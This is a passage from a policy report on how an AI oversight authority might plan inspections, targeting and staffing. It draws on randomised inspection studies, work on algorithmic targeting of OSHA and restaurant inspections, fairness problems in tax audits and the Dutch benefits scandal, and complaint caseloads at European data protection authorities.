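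Duflo and colleagues then used a model of the regulator's behaviour to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of which plants were chosen. In their simulations, inspections assigned by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The factor of three depends on the model, because the experiment had no group in which officials chose where the extra visits went. An AI authority cannot count on a similar gain in its first years, because Gujarat's officials had already inspected many of these plants and a new authority will have no past inspections to draw on. Even with that experience, the officials had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An authority with a fixed budget may therefore do better to hire someone to analyse complaints and test results than to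 hire another inspector.

A single bad case can also require several inspections. One plant in the regulator's records was inspected four times and received two closure orders between September 2008 and June 2009 before officials accepted its improvements. If an AI authority budgets for one inspection per company, a case like this would use the inspections planned for three other companies.

The results in Gujarat differ from those in California partly because most plants in Gujarat already had some contact with inspectors, whereas the Californian researchers compared a visit with no visit. Telle's data also suggest that repeat visits add less, though the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. Firms audited in both of the previous two years had violations 23 points less often than firms audited in neither, well short of twice the 15-point effect of an audit in the previous year.

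### Threatening an inspection

Before its audits began, the Norwegian agency tested whether the prospect of an inspection was enough to reduce violations, which would let an authority save staff by sending letters. It wrote to randomly chosen importers, announcing that it would audit more firms and reminding them that it could report serious violations to the police. Inspectors later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that had received the letter and 33 percent of those that had not. The difference could be due to chance, and it shrinks to 2 percentage points after adjusting for the type and size of firm. The standard error is 6 points, so the letter could still have reduced violations by as much as 10 points. In Gujarat, letters reminding plants of their obligations also had no significant effect.

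Letters did work in a Danish experiment with over 40,000 taxpayers, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority randomly chose half of the taxpayers for a thorough audit. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. In the working-paper version, Kleven and colleagues report that people who received a letter declared more of the income they had to report themselves, and that the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. Telle points out that the letters gave probabilities of 50 and 100 percent, far above normal, and considers the effects surprisingly small for such a threat.

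Telle suggests that the Norwegian letter failed because the agency normally responds to a violation with a warning and penalises only firms that do not respond to it. A firm can therefore wait for an inspection before fixing violations. In the theory's terms, the fine for a first discovery is close to zero, so a higher detection probability adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. This would also explain why audits changed the behaviour of audited firms. Telle could not rule out the simpler explanation that firms did not read or believe the letter.

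The same thing could happen with AI, because the AI Office prefers to start with dialogue and national authorities start with an order to correct the breach. If companies conclude that they will only have to correct a first breach, hiring more inspectors will improve compliance at the companies they visit but have little effect on the rest. An authority that wants its inspections to deter other companies has to fine some companies for serious breaches the first time it finds them. Those cases take longer than warnings, so the authority needs lawyers as well as inspectors.

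### What companies leave out of their own reports

The Norwegian lottery also showed how much firms leave out when they audit themselves. Officials used the same form on visits as firms did when reporting by post. The agency assigned the two kinds of audit by lot, so the true violation rates in both groups should have been about equal. Visits revealed violations at 54 percent of firms and self-audits at 30 percent. This 24-point gap has a standard error of 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Self-audits missed more than four in ten of the violating firms that visits would have found.

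Some of those firms may have hidden violations, and others may not have known the rules. An authority that relies on the forms misses the breach in either case. Suppose an AI authority asked 100 employers to assess their hiring software and 30 admitted a breach. If the employers underreported to the same degree as the Norwegian importers, inspectors who visited all 100 would find breaches at 54. Nobody knows whether employers would underreport that much, but the authority could find out by visiting a random sample of those that reported no breach.

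The Danish experiment suggests a way to narrow the gap without visiting every company. Employers, banks and other third parties report much of what people earn directly to the tax authority. According to the NBER paper *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat? Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, third parties reported 95 percent of all income. Taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 percent of that income and on 37 percent of the income they reported themselves. These figures imply that people hid about 2 percent of their income overall, and that almost nine-tenths of the hidden amount came from the self-reported part. The paper attributes the low overall rate more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

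AI providers' incident reports are self-reported, but a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool or a bank that uses a scoring system may have its own record of the same failure, which the authority can compare with the provider's report. Complaints and insiders' tips are a weaker check because people complain only about what they happen to notice, whereas a Danish employer reports every salary. The Danish result is still a reason for staff to match complaints against companies' reports before deciding where to inspect, because a serious complaint with no corresponding report may indicate concealment.

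Telle proposes that agencies require an outside party to approve self-audits. But the outside party must not depend on the company. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to please them. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) reports a two-year experiment in which a reform to curb this conflict made the audits more truthful and reduced pollution. AI developers that hire and pay their own evaluators create a similar conflict. If an authority can trust outside evaluations, it needs fewer technical specialists to repeat them.

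### Publicising penalties

An authority can also try to influence companies it has not visited by publicising its actions against others. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff with the neighbours of those just below it.

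At workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a press release led to 1.68 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years, a 73 percent fall from the average of 2.3. Johnson's *Online Appendix* gives a standard error of 0.64, so the true fall could be anywhere from about a fifth of the violations to all of them. Within 50 kilometres, the fall was 0.66 violations, or 30 percent.

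Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. This figure depends on estimates of how a release affects neighbouring workplaces and how an inspection affects the workplace inspected. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the second estimate comes from other research, in which an inspection led to 48 percent fewer violations at later visits. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of "at least 40" inspections. Publicity looks efficient on either figure, but an authority should not cut inspections because it has started issuing press releases.

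Johnson acknowledged in a 2022 presentation that the ideal experiment would have assigned press releases at random. This design is weaker, because a cutoff gives a fair comparison only if neither firms nor inspectors could push a penalty to one side of it. Johnson found no suspicious cluster of penalties near the cutoff, and OSHA had not announced the rule publicly. But its offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson observed a difference of 0.40 violations between the two groups of neighbours. He had to divide this by 0.24 to estimate the effect of a release, which multiplied any error in the 0.40 by about four.

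Johnson could also see violations only at workplaces that OSHA later inspected. If a press release prevented accidents at the worst workplaces, OSHA would have had less reason to visit them, and the remaining sample would look safer than it was. He therefore looked separately at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance and found a similar fall in penalties, though with more uncertainty.

The effect seems to depend on pressure from workers. Johnson found no improvement in areas where unions were weak, and he concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly demands from their staff. An AI authority's announcements would need a similar group that can put pressure on a company, such as business customers who can switch suppliers or engineers who can leave. The largest AI developers already get constant press coverage, so one more story may have little effect on them. An announcement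 could do more harm to a small maker of hiring software whose customers have never heard of a problem.

Publicity may also affect an authority's workload. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses the same penalty cutoff to study whether press releases affect the number of tips from employees. An authority that publicises a case should have staff free to read tips in the following weeks, in case employees elsewhere recognise the same practice.

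### Few developers, many ordinary companies

No authority could repeat the California study on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. With 818 firms, the study's confidence interval for injuries extended about 8 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With 60 firms and equally variable outcomes, it would extend about 29 points, so a programme that cut incidents by a quarter could appear to have no effect or even to increase them. With five developers, the comparison would be meaningless.

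The most serious harms are also too rare to count, so an authority can instead count precautions, such as the share of required tests that a developer actually carried out. That would show whether inspections change the developer's conduct, but not how much safer the public had become.

There are so few developers that the authority can inspect all of them every year, so choosing whom to visit matters less. The Norwegian evidence on self-audits is more relevant here than the Gujarat evidence on targeting. Developers know far more about their models than any outsider, and much of what an authority learns will come from their own tests and reports. The authority therefore needs enough specialists to repeat some of those tests, even when every report is reassuring.

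The many employers, lenders and software makers that the high-risk rules will cover from December 2027 are much more like the Norwegian importers. The harms they cause are harder to count than injuries, since a rejected job applicant rarely learns that software was at fault, but inspectors can record breaches on a standard form. With about 50 visits and 100 to 200 self-audits a year, the Norwegian agency needed only three years to estimate how many firms broke the rules, how much self-audits missed and whether audits changed behaviour. An AI authority could copy the design with a similar number of inspections. It should also record how serious each breach is, because the Norwegian agency did not, and Telle could not tell whether its audits had prevented dangerous or trivial violations.

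## Studies of targeting: which firms to inspect

Targeting means choosing whom to inspect by predicted risk or predicted benefit instead of at random. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations of Gujarat, inspecting plants chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as inspecting plants chosen by lottery. Researchers in the United States have used records of workplace injuries, restaurant hygiene, water pollution and tax to study whether a statistical model could choose better than officials do. If better targeting doubles the harm that each inspection prevents, an authority gains as much as it would by doubling its inspections.

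### The federal workplace-safety study

OSHA and its partner state agencies are responsible for millions of workplaces but inspect fewer than one in a hundred, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose many of its inspections through a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. OSHA used a yearly survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in dangerous industries to put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect into software, which picked that many at random.

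Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to estimate the effect of inspections on serious injuries, those that cause workers to miss days of work. Each inspection prevented an estimated 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

The 9 percent figure had to be adjusted because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces OSHA inspected. By the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces drawn and 28 percent of the others. In their online appendix, which covers 16,141 entries on the lists from 2001 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues report that being drawn reduced serious injuries by about 3.5 percent. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the true reduction is probably between almost zero and 7 percent. The estimated effect of an actual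 inspection is larger, but its margin of error is larger in the same proportion.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reviewed an earlier analysis that followed the researchers' preregistered plan. The estimated effect of being drawn in that analysis was 3 percent (p = 0.07), which the reviewers called "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The California result makes a real effect more believable, but an authority should not plan around exactly 9 percent.

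An oversight body can be more confident that the inspections were worth their cost. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that each inspection yielded a social benefit of about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it cost OSHA. If the true effect were a quarter as large, the benefit would still be about nine times OSHA's cost. Neither ratio counts what employers spent to make their workplaces safer.

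### What better targeting could have achieved

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors elsewhere. They randomly split the lottery sample in half and used one half to build models that predicted injuries and the effect of an inspection. In the other half, they took the workplaces that a new targeting rule would have favoured and compared those OSHA had drawn in the lottery with those it had not. They repeated the split 250 times and extended the results to the rest of OSHA's lists. The results are simulations, because OSHA never used the new rules, but the lottery makes them more reliable than most simulations.

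| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest reduction predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain came from the first rule, which needs only a spreadsheet. OSHA had ranked workplaces by a single year's injury rate from two years earlier. As Conversable Economist points out, a workplace can have one terrible year by bad luck, fix the problem and still top such a list. A four-year record identifies lasting danger better.

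Some of the gain probably also came from visiting larger workplaces. OSHA's lists used injuries per 100 workers, whereas the new rules used total injuries, which tend to be higher where more people work. Larger workplaces may take longer to inspect, so the same number of inspections could require more staff. An AI authority would face the same trade-off if it ranked products by the number of people they affect.

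The estimated gain shrank before publication. A 2019 working paper by Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries, worth over $1 billion across the decade. The published version gives estimates of up to twice as many injuries and up to $850 million. Both versions find a large gain, but an authority should not halve its number of inspectors because a model is estimated to double their effect.

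### Expected harm and preventable harm

The second rule in the table ranks workplaces by expected harm, meaning the injuries that will happen if nobody inspects. The third ranks them by the expected reduction in harm, meaning the injuries an inspection would prevent. The two rankings can differ a lot. Suppose an authority can inspect two of four makers of hiring software and knows how many applicants each product will wrongly reject next year.

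| Maker | Wrongful rejections without an inspection | Share an inspection prevents | Rejections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| B | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| C | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| D | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The authority prevents 110 wrongful rejections if it inspects A and B, which have the highest expected harm, and 260 if it inspects C and D, where it expects the largest reduction. An inspection might prevent a smaller share of the harm at A than at C because A already has a large compliance team and a fault that nobody yet knows how to correct, while C has never tested its product on older applicants. If inspections prevented the same share everywhere, the two rankings would be identical and A and B would be the right choice.

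An authority can estimate the first column from ordinary records. To estimate the second, it has to compare a great many inspected and uninspected firms of each kind. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, studied this problem using data from five randomised trials of interventions such as job training, smaller school classes and acupuncture. When they gave their model some of the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate benefits accurately, targeting by benefit clearly beat targeting by risk. With the information actually available in most of the trials, the estimates of benefit were too poor to rely on.

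None of those trials involved inspections, but the OSHA study supports the same conclusion. Even with thousands of workplaces in the lottery, targeting by expected reduction prevented only slightly more injuries than targeting by expected harm (2.2 times against 2.1). In Johnson and colleagues' check on the lists from 2007 to 2010, targeting by expected harm did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error. An AI authority that makes 50 inspections a year cannot estimate the reduction for each firm. It can rank firms by expected harm and let experienced staff pass over those where a visit would clearly change nothing, such as a firm already rebuilding its product under an order.

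### Restaurants and water pollution

Most other studies of targeting predict violations instead of harm. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues held an open competition in Boston to predict hygiene violations from past inspections and Yelp reviews (*Crowdsourcing City Government*, 2016). More than 700 people registered, for prizes totalling $5,000. The organisers tested the final entries on 364 inspections that the city carried out over the following six weeks. Inspectors found 3,604 violations, with a major violation counted as two minor ones and a severe violation as five. The organisers calculated that 364 inspections chosen by the winning algorithm would have found 5,406, or 50 percent more, and that 219 would have been enough to match the city's total. These are projections, because no inspector followed the algorithm's choices during the test.

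Chicago went further and put a model into use in 2015. City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that food businesses with critical violations "were discovered over one week earlier during a two-month evaluation". This evaluation was also a simulation, in which analysts rearranged inspections from September and October 2014 into the order the model would have chosen. According to slides on Data-Smart City Solutions, inspectors would have found 69 percent of the critical violations in the first half of the work, compared with 55 percent in the order they actually followed.

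*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that the model's predictions depended most on which inspector had last visited the restaurant. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups. The strictest group had reported critical violations in 41 percent of its inspections, and the most lenient in 2 percent. A last visit from the strictest group multiplied a restaurant's predicted odds of a critical violation by 4.7, while a critical violation at that visit multiplied them by about 1.5. In the simulation, all 99 restaurants last visited by the strictest group were among the first 234 of 1,637 inspections.

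Kannan and colleagues also looked for a benefit after 2015. If the model helped inspectors catch problems sooner, they should have found violations on a smaller share of visits prompted by complaints. Instead, inspectors found violations more often on both routine and complaint visits. The researchers suggest that inspectors may have become stricter or that the mix of restaurants may have changed, so these figures don't show whether the model worked.

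For water pollution, the possible gains look larger. Stanford News (2018) reports that American regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and can inspect fewer than 10 percent of them in a year. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, predicted which facilities would fail an inspection and calculated that inspecting the riskiest could detect over seven times as many violations as current practice. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says the same study shows that regulators could double the number of violations they detect. This lower figure applies if every facility keeps some chance of inspection and each state keeps its own inspection budget. It is the more useful estimate because real agencies face limits like these, but it too comes from past data.

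### When inspectors override the ranking

Inspectors also have to follow a ranking for it to do any good. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in a large American city between February and March 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then combined their choices with those of two algorithms, put the list in random order, and asked the inspectors to work down it. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other used machine learning and Yelp data.

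Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly had an average of 6.8 weighted violations, and those that either algorithm had picked had about five more. The simple average did about as well as machine learning, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

The inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. They reached 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so they had a lot of choice. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether they were saving travel time, catching up on overdue visits or concentrating on more serious violations, and found little evidence of any of these. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the city had not told inspectors that an algorithm produced the extra names. They seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb about which restaurants were dirty.

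The researchers also interviewed 29 inspection departments. A few had tried algorithms, but all had since gone back to simpler methods. The published version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* extends the interviews to 55 departments and reports that all of them left inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

An AI authority should not take that freedom away completely, because a specialist may know that a company has just replaced the system that caused its complaints. It could ask inspectors to record a reason each time they skip a firm near the top of the list. After a year or two, managers could compare the breaches found at the firms inspectors chose instead with those found at the firms on the list. The comparison would be fair only if the authority also inspected some of the skipped firms.

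### What past inspections and complaints leave out

A model trained on inspection records has data only on the firms that inspectors visited. If an authority has only ever visited large companies, its records contain no violations at small ones, and a model may rate small companies as safe for that reason. The authority then keeps visiting large companies and collects more evidence about them. As in Chicago, the records also reflect how strict each inspector was.

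Records go out of date, too. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, studied 9,505 routine inspections in Santa Clara County, California, and looked closely at eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. A score based on each restaurant's last inspection flagged none of them beforehand. The researchers then added online reviews posted since that inspection, which a language model had sorted for signs of danger. With the reviews, the system flagged seven of the eight, on average 117 days before the closure.

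This is also a test on past data, with very few cases, but two of its rules would suit complaints about AI. The first is to ignore reviews written before the last inspection, because an inspector has already checked the conditions they describe. The researchers broke this rule by mistake in an early version and reported that the system gave 309 days' warning, which was 100 days too many. For AI, an authority would need to record which version of a product each complaint concerns, since an update may have fixed the fault or introduced a new one.

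The second rule gives a lone review 30 percent of its normal weight unless the restaurant already has a poor record or the review describes something severe. This reduced false alarms from three to two without missing any of the seven closures. Some false alarms may have been real problems that the restaurant fixed before anyone checked.

Signals from the public have also helped inspectors choose where to go. Bhat and colleagues describe a system that Google and Harvard tested with health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago. It directed inspectors to restaurants whose visitors later searched the web for symptoms of food poisoning. Inspectors found 52.3 percent of these restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7 percent of those inspected routinely.

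Complaints give less even coverage than web searches, because they come only from people who notice a problem, know where to report it and have the time. They can also reflect prejudice. Kannan and colleagues cite research from outside Chicago in which residents were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. Chicago left complaint inspections out of its training data partly for this reason.

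Complaints about AI will probably over-represent chatbots and social media, where users can see the output, and under-represent software that rejects job or loan applicants out of their sight. A chatbot that draws a thousand complaints is therefore not necessarily more harmful than a credit-scoring system that draws none. An authority can use complaints to rank chatbots against each other, but it needs other evidence to decide how many inspections to give to credit scoring.

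### Firms that learn the rule

A company that knows how an authority chooses which firms to inspect may try to look safer without improving its safety. This is easiest when the authority relies on the company's own reports. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that OSHA, by relying on reported injury rates, visits many firms that follow the rules and misses dangerous ones with inaccurate records. If an AI authority inspected the companies that filed the most incident reports, it would give every company a reason to file fewer.

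OSHA had some protection against this. It audited a random sample of survey answers and imposed large fines for false ones. Each year its lists also included some workplaces that had not answered or had reported suspiciously few injuries. The threshold was hard to aim for, because it depended on injuries two years earlier and usually changed from year to year. Johnson and colleagues found no cluster of workplaces reporting just below it.

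OSHA's lists had little deterrent effect. A workplace just above the threshold for a list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within about two years than one just below. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the threshold had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. OSHA had not told workplaces that they were on a list, so they could hardly respond to the higher risk of inspection.

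An authority can avoid some of this conflict by announcing which kinds of firm face a high chance of inspection, while keeping the exact score secret and choosing the firms by lottery. It should announce criteria on which a firm can improve its standing only by reducing the danger. "Makers of hiring software that have not published an independent test" would be a better criterion than "makers with many incident reports". The authority would still have to check that the tests were honest.

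### Unequal burdens

Targeting can leave some people with less protection. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, re-ran Chicago's model over 16 periods of 60 days and compared nine parts of the city. Inspectors found critical violations at about the same speed everywhere under the old schedule, but under the model's schedule, finding them took at least 10 days longer than average in two parts of the city. Each inspector worked in a limited area, so the model scheduled earlier visits in districts with strict inspectors and later visits in the others.

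Singh and colleagues compared restaurants that both strict and lenient inspectors had visited and confirmed that the inspectors, rather than the restaurants, caused most of the difference. They found that training fairer models helped only in part. Two simpler changes worked better. One was to hide the inspector's identity from the model when it made its predictions, and the other was to use the model only to reorder each inspector's own visits. An AI authority with regional offices could adopt the reordering method at no cost.

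In tax enforcement, the unequal burden falls on the people under investigation. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race and did not use it to choose whom to audit. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low earners, and it came largely from the agency's focus on wrongly claimed credits, which are usually small sums. When the researchers simulated a policy that targeted the largest amounts of unpaid tax, Black taxpayers no longer faced higher audit rates.

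Such cases are attractive because they are easy to prove. Conversable Economist gives the example of ten audits of people who earn over $10 million. Nine may find nothing while the tenth recovers $500,000, which is a poor result if managers count successful cases but an excellent one if they count money. An AI authority that counts violations will similarly be drawn to small companies with missing paperwork. It has less reason to inspect them if it weights each violation by the harm it does.

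The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a grave example of bad targeting. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error and fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and officials were not told why a score was high. The authority stopped payments and demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits, often over small mistakes. It wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many fell into severe debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

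The model was only part of the cause, since harsh recovery rules and officials' suspicions did much of the damage. The companies an AI authority inspects can defend themselves better than most parents can, but a small foreign-owned company could still suffer from a score that nobody can explain. The authority should treat a high score only as a reason to inspect, never as evidence of a breach, and should be able to tell a company which facts led to the inspection.

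Designers create some unequal burdens before they train any model. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, a study of models for American water regulation, shows that design choices, such as which facilities an enforcement programme covers, can create or reduce these disparities. Before adopting a ranking, an AI authority could compare the firms the ranking would select by size, country and sector, and ask which groups of the public would be left without inspections.

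### The random inspection share

An authority can correct many of these problems by choosing some firms to inspect at random. Random inspections reach firms that nobody complains about, and they show how often the model is wrong about firms it rates as safe. They also give every firm some chance of being inspected.

Suppose an authority oversees 2,000 firms and can inspect 100 of them a year. Its model rates 120 firms as high risk, and inspectors find breaches at 40 percent of those they visit. If all 100 inspections go to this group, the authority finds 40 breaches but learns nothing about the other 1,880 firms.

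Now suppose the authority inspects 80 high-risk firms and 20 drawn at random from the rest. If inspectors find breaches at 10 percent of the random group, they uncover 32 plus 2, or 34 in total. That is six fewer a year, or 15 percent less, than if they had inspected 100 high-risk firms.

In return, it can estimate how many firms break the rules. The 80 high-risk firms inspected represent 120, so their 32 breaches represent 48. The 20 firms inspected at random represent 1,880, so their 2 breaches represent 188. The total is 236 firms, or about 12 percent, whereas dividing breaches by inspections would have given 34 percent. About four-fifths of the firms in breach are in the group that the model rated as safer.

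One year of 20 random inspections gives only a rough estimate of how many firms are in breach. Three years with the same results would give 6 breaches in 60 inspections, and the number of firms in breach among the 1,880 would probably lie between about 70 and 390. That range is still wide, but it would show whether the authority had overlooked a serious problem. If most of the six breaches were in one sector, the authority would know to inspect that sector next.

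Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023) developed a more efficient version with the IRS, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The agency wants to find unpaid tax and to get an unbiased estimate of the national total. Their method groups tax returns by predicted risk and selects at random within each group, drawing more where the risk is higher. Because every return has a known chance of selection, analysts can weight the results as in the example above. In simulations on past random audits, the method recovered about as much money as approaches that gave no unbiased estimate. The loss from a random share may therefore be well below 15 percent if the authority chooses all its inspections by lot instead of setting a separate random group aside.

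The loss from choosing firms at random also depends on how good the model is. A new AI authority with a poor ranking loses little by choosing at random and has the most to learn, so it could start by choosing perhaps half of its routine inspections that way. It could reduce the share once the ranking has proved reliable, but with no random inspections it would not notice if the ranking stopped working.

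### What an AI authority could use as predictors

Johnson and colleagues' models used each workplace's size, industry, location and age, its record of injuries and inspections, recent complaints, and how promptly the firm paid its bills. An AI authority could get most of this information for a software company. It would also know what the product does, roughly how many people it affects, whose general-purpose model it runs on, and what complaints and incident reports have come in. Providers will have to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, which gives the authority a list to choose from.

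The authority will lack anything like OSHA's injury survey, which recorded harm at both inspected and uninspected workplaces. Without such a measure, it can't check whether the firms it rates as dangerous actually do more harm. It could create one for some products. For example, staff could send the same set of invented job applications through every hiring tool on the market and compare how each treats older and younger applicants. This would take far less time than inspecting every maker. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab is helping the US Environmental Protection Agency pursue a similar idea, using satellites to detect emissions and the results to choose inspections.

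The authority could start with a simple ranking, since the four-year average in the OSHA study and the simple average in the restaurant pilot captured most or all of the gain from machine learning. It could multiply the number of people a product affects by the seriousness of the harm the product could do, and move a product up if it has failed a test or attracted several independent complaints since its last major update. One analyst could probably maintain this list, and inspectors could see why each firm was on it.

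## Complaint caseloads at data protection authorities

An oversight body that uses complaints to help decide whom to inspect needs staff to read them. Complaints under the AI Act are too new to show how many. The closest record comes from Europe's data protection authorities, which have taken complaints from the public under the GDPR since 2018. Several had their busiest year in 2025.

### The Irish figures

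Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles complaints about Irish organisations and leads EU supervision of the technology companies based in the country. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the commission received 16,160 new cases that year, concluded 11,734 and had 295 staff at the end of it. That is about 55 cases received and 40 concluded per employee. An AI authority expecting 10,000 complaints a year might divide by 40 and ask for 250 staff.

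The answer would be nearly meaningless, partly because the Commission counts as a case any contact that needs more than a first reply, including a request for advice. Staff formally examined only 3,385 of the year's cases as complaints, and the Commission concluded 2,569 complaints, or about 9 per employee. Dividing 10,000 by 9 gives more than 1,100 people.

Most of the 295 staff also do other work. In 2025 they received 6,521 breach notices, in which organisations report leaked or lost personal data. They took more than 6,600 calls, received 1,015 requests for help from other European regulators, and finished a large inquiry that led to a €530 million fine for TikTok. The report lists the heads of 16 teams, only three of which have "complaints" in their names. If 100 of the staff worked on cases, they concluded an average of about 117 each, compared with 40 if all 295 did.

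Complaints vary widely in how much work they take. One complainant wanted the words "multiple carers" removed from a report because they seemed to imply that the complainant had left a child with several people. Staff had to investigate who had looked after the child, and they decided the phrase was accurate after learning that medical professionals had. In the statistics, this case counts the same as one that a single email to the company would settle.

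The changes from year to year are more useful to a planner than the ratios. The Commission received 581 more cases than it concluded in 2024, and 4,426 more in 2025. That year, cases grew by 45 percent and the budget by about 4 percent. Two-thirds of the complaints that staff concluded in 2025 dated from earlier years, and staff closed only about a quarter of the year's new complaints by the end of December.

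Cases also arrive unevenly. The Commission logged 1,879 in October, 40 percent more than in an average month. An authority with just enough staff for the average month will fall behind in a month like that.

### Caseloads elsewhere

Other authorities count complaints differently. BayLDA's *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Bavarian authority for the private sector, combines complaints with tips from people not affected by the breach. HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit*, the annual report for the German state of Hesse, adds written requests for advice. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees only the EU's own institutions, separates complaints the EDPS could take up from those it had no power to handle. Linklaters, a law firm,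 summarises the Dutch authority's complaints report.

| Authority | Submissions in 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Formal or admissible complaints | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 16,160 | 45% | 3,385 (21%) | About a quarter of the year's complaints closed by December |
| Netherlands | Over 13,500 | 75% | 5,077 (38%) | Timely replies became harder |
| Bavaria, private sector | 9,746 | 61% | About 6,500 (67%) | 62% of the complaints closed had taken under three months |
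| Hesse | 8,488 | 48% | 6,070 (72%) | Longer handling times expected |
| EDPS | 2,858 | 331% | 133 (5%) | 79 closed in the year, 180 open at its end |

The Bavarian authority has 43 posts and received about 227 submissions per post, four times the Irish figure. For formal complaints alone, it received thirteen times as many per post. This gap doesn't measure how fast officials work, because the Irish Commission settles many disputes before it counts them as complaints and also runs inquiries into some of the world's largest companies. The Bavarian figure also covers only submissions received, and the authority's backlog, which its report calls a "Schuldenberg" (mountain of debt), grew throughout the year.

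Bavaria's short closing times cover only complaints that staff have closed. If an authority receives 100 complaints, closes 60 simple ones within three months and leaves 40 hard ones open, it can truthfully report that it closed every completed case within three months. An AI authority should therefore also publish the age of its open cases.

Staff numbers have not kept pace with caseloads. Hesse's have stayed the same in recent years. Bavaria's last two-year budget created ten posts, and the authority had filled or promised nine of them by the end of 2025. The draft budget for 2026 and 2027 adds none.

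Complaints have also left less time for other work. The Bavarian authority answered 1,274 written requests for advice in 2025, the fewest since the GDPR took effect, and says its limited resources force it to set priorities in giving advice. In the Netherlands, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that in 2024, before the latest surge, it could do too few investigations on its own initiative. An AI authority in that position would have little time to look for harms that nobody complains about.

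### Complaints written with AI

Several authorities blame chatbots for part of the increase. The Bavarian report describes people who forward their whole conversation with a chatbot, or send letters with the chatbot's placeholders still empty. Some letters contain details that the chatbot invented and the sender did not check. Staff then have to ask what really happened, which lengthens the case. The Data Protection Commission found that AI made the paperwork longer and more complex, and often led people to submit inaccurate or invalid requests.

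According to BayLDA, chatbots also tell people, quite accurately, that a data protection complaint is an easy and free way to get an official to look into a dispute. The underlying dispute may be with an employer, an insurer or a former spouse. Such cases lead to burdensome follow-up unusually often, including lawsuits and complaints against the officials.

Most complaints to the EDPS fall outside its powers. It received 2,725 of these in 2025, nearly five times the 555 it received in 2024. (Its report calls this an increase of almost 500 percent, but the increase is 391 percent.) Most were about companies, national authorities or international organisations. The EDPS links the surge to AI tools that may be misdirecting people. Admissible complaints rose by only 23 percent, to 133.

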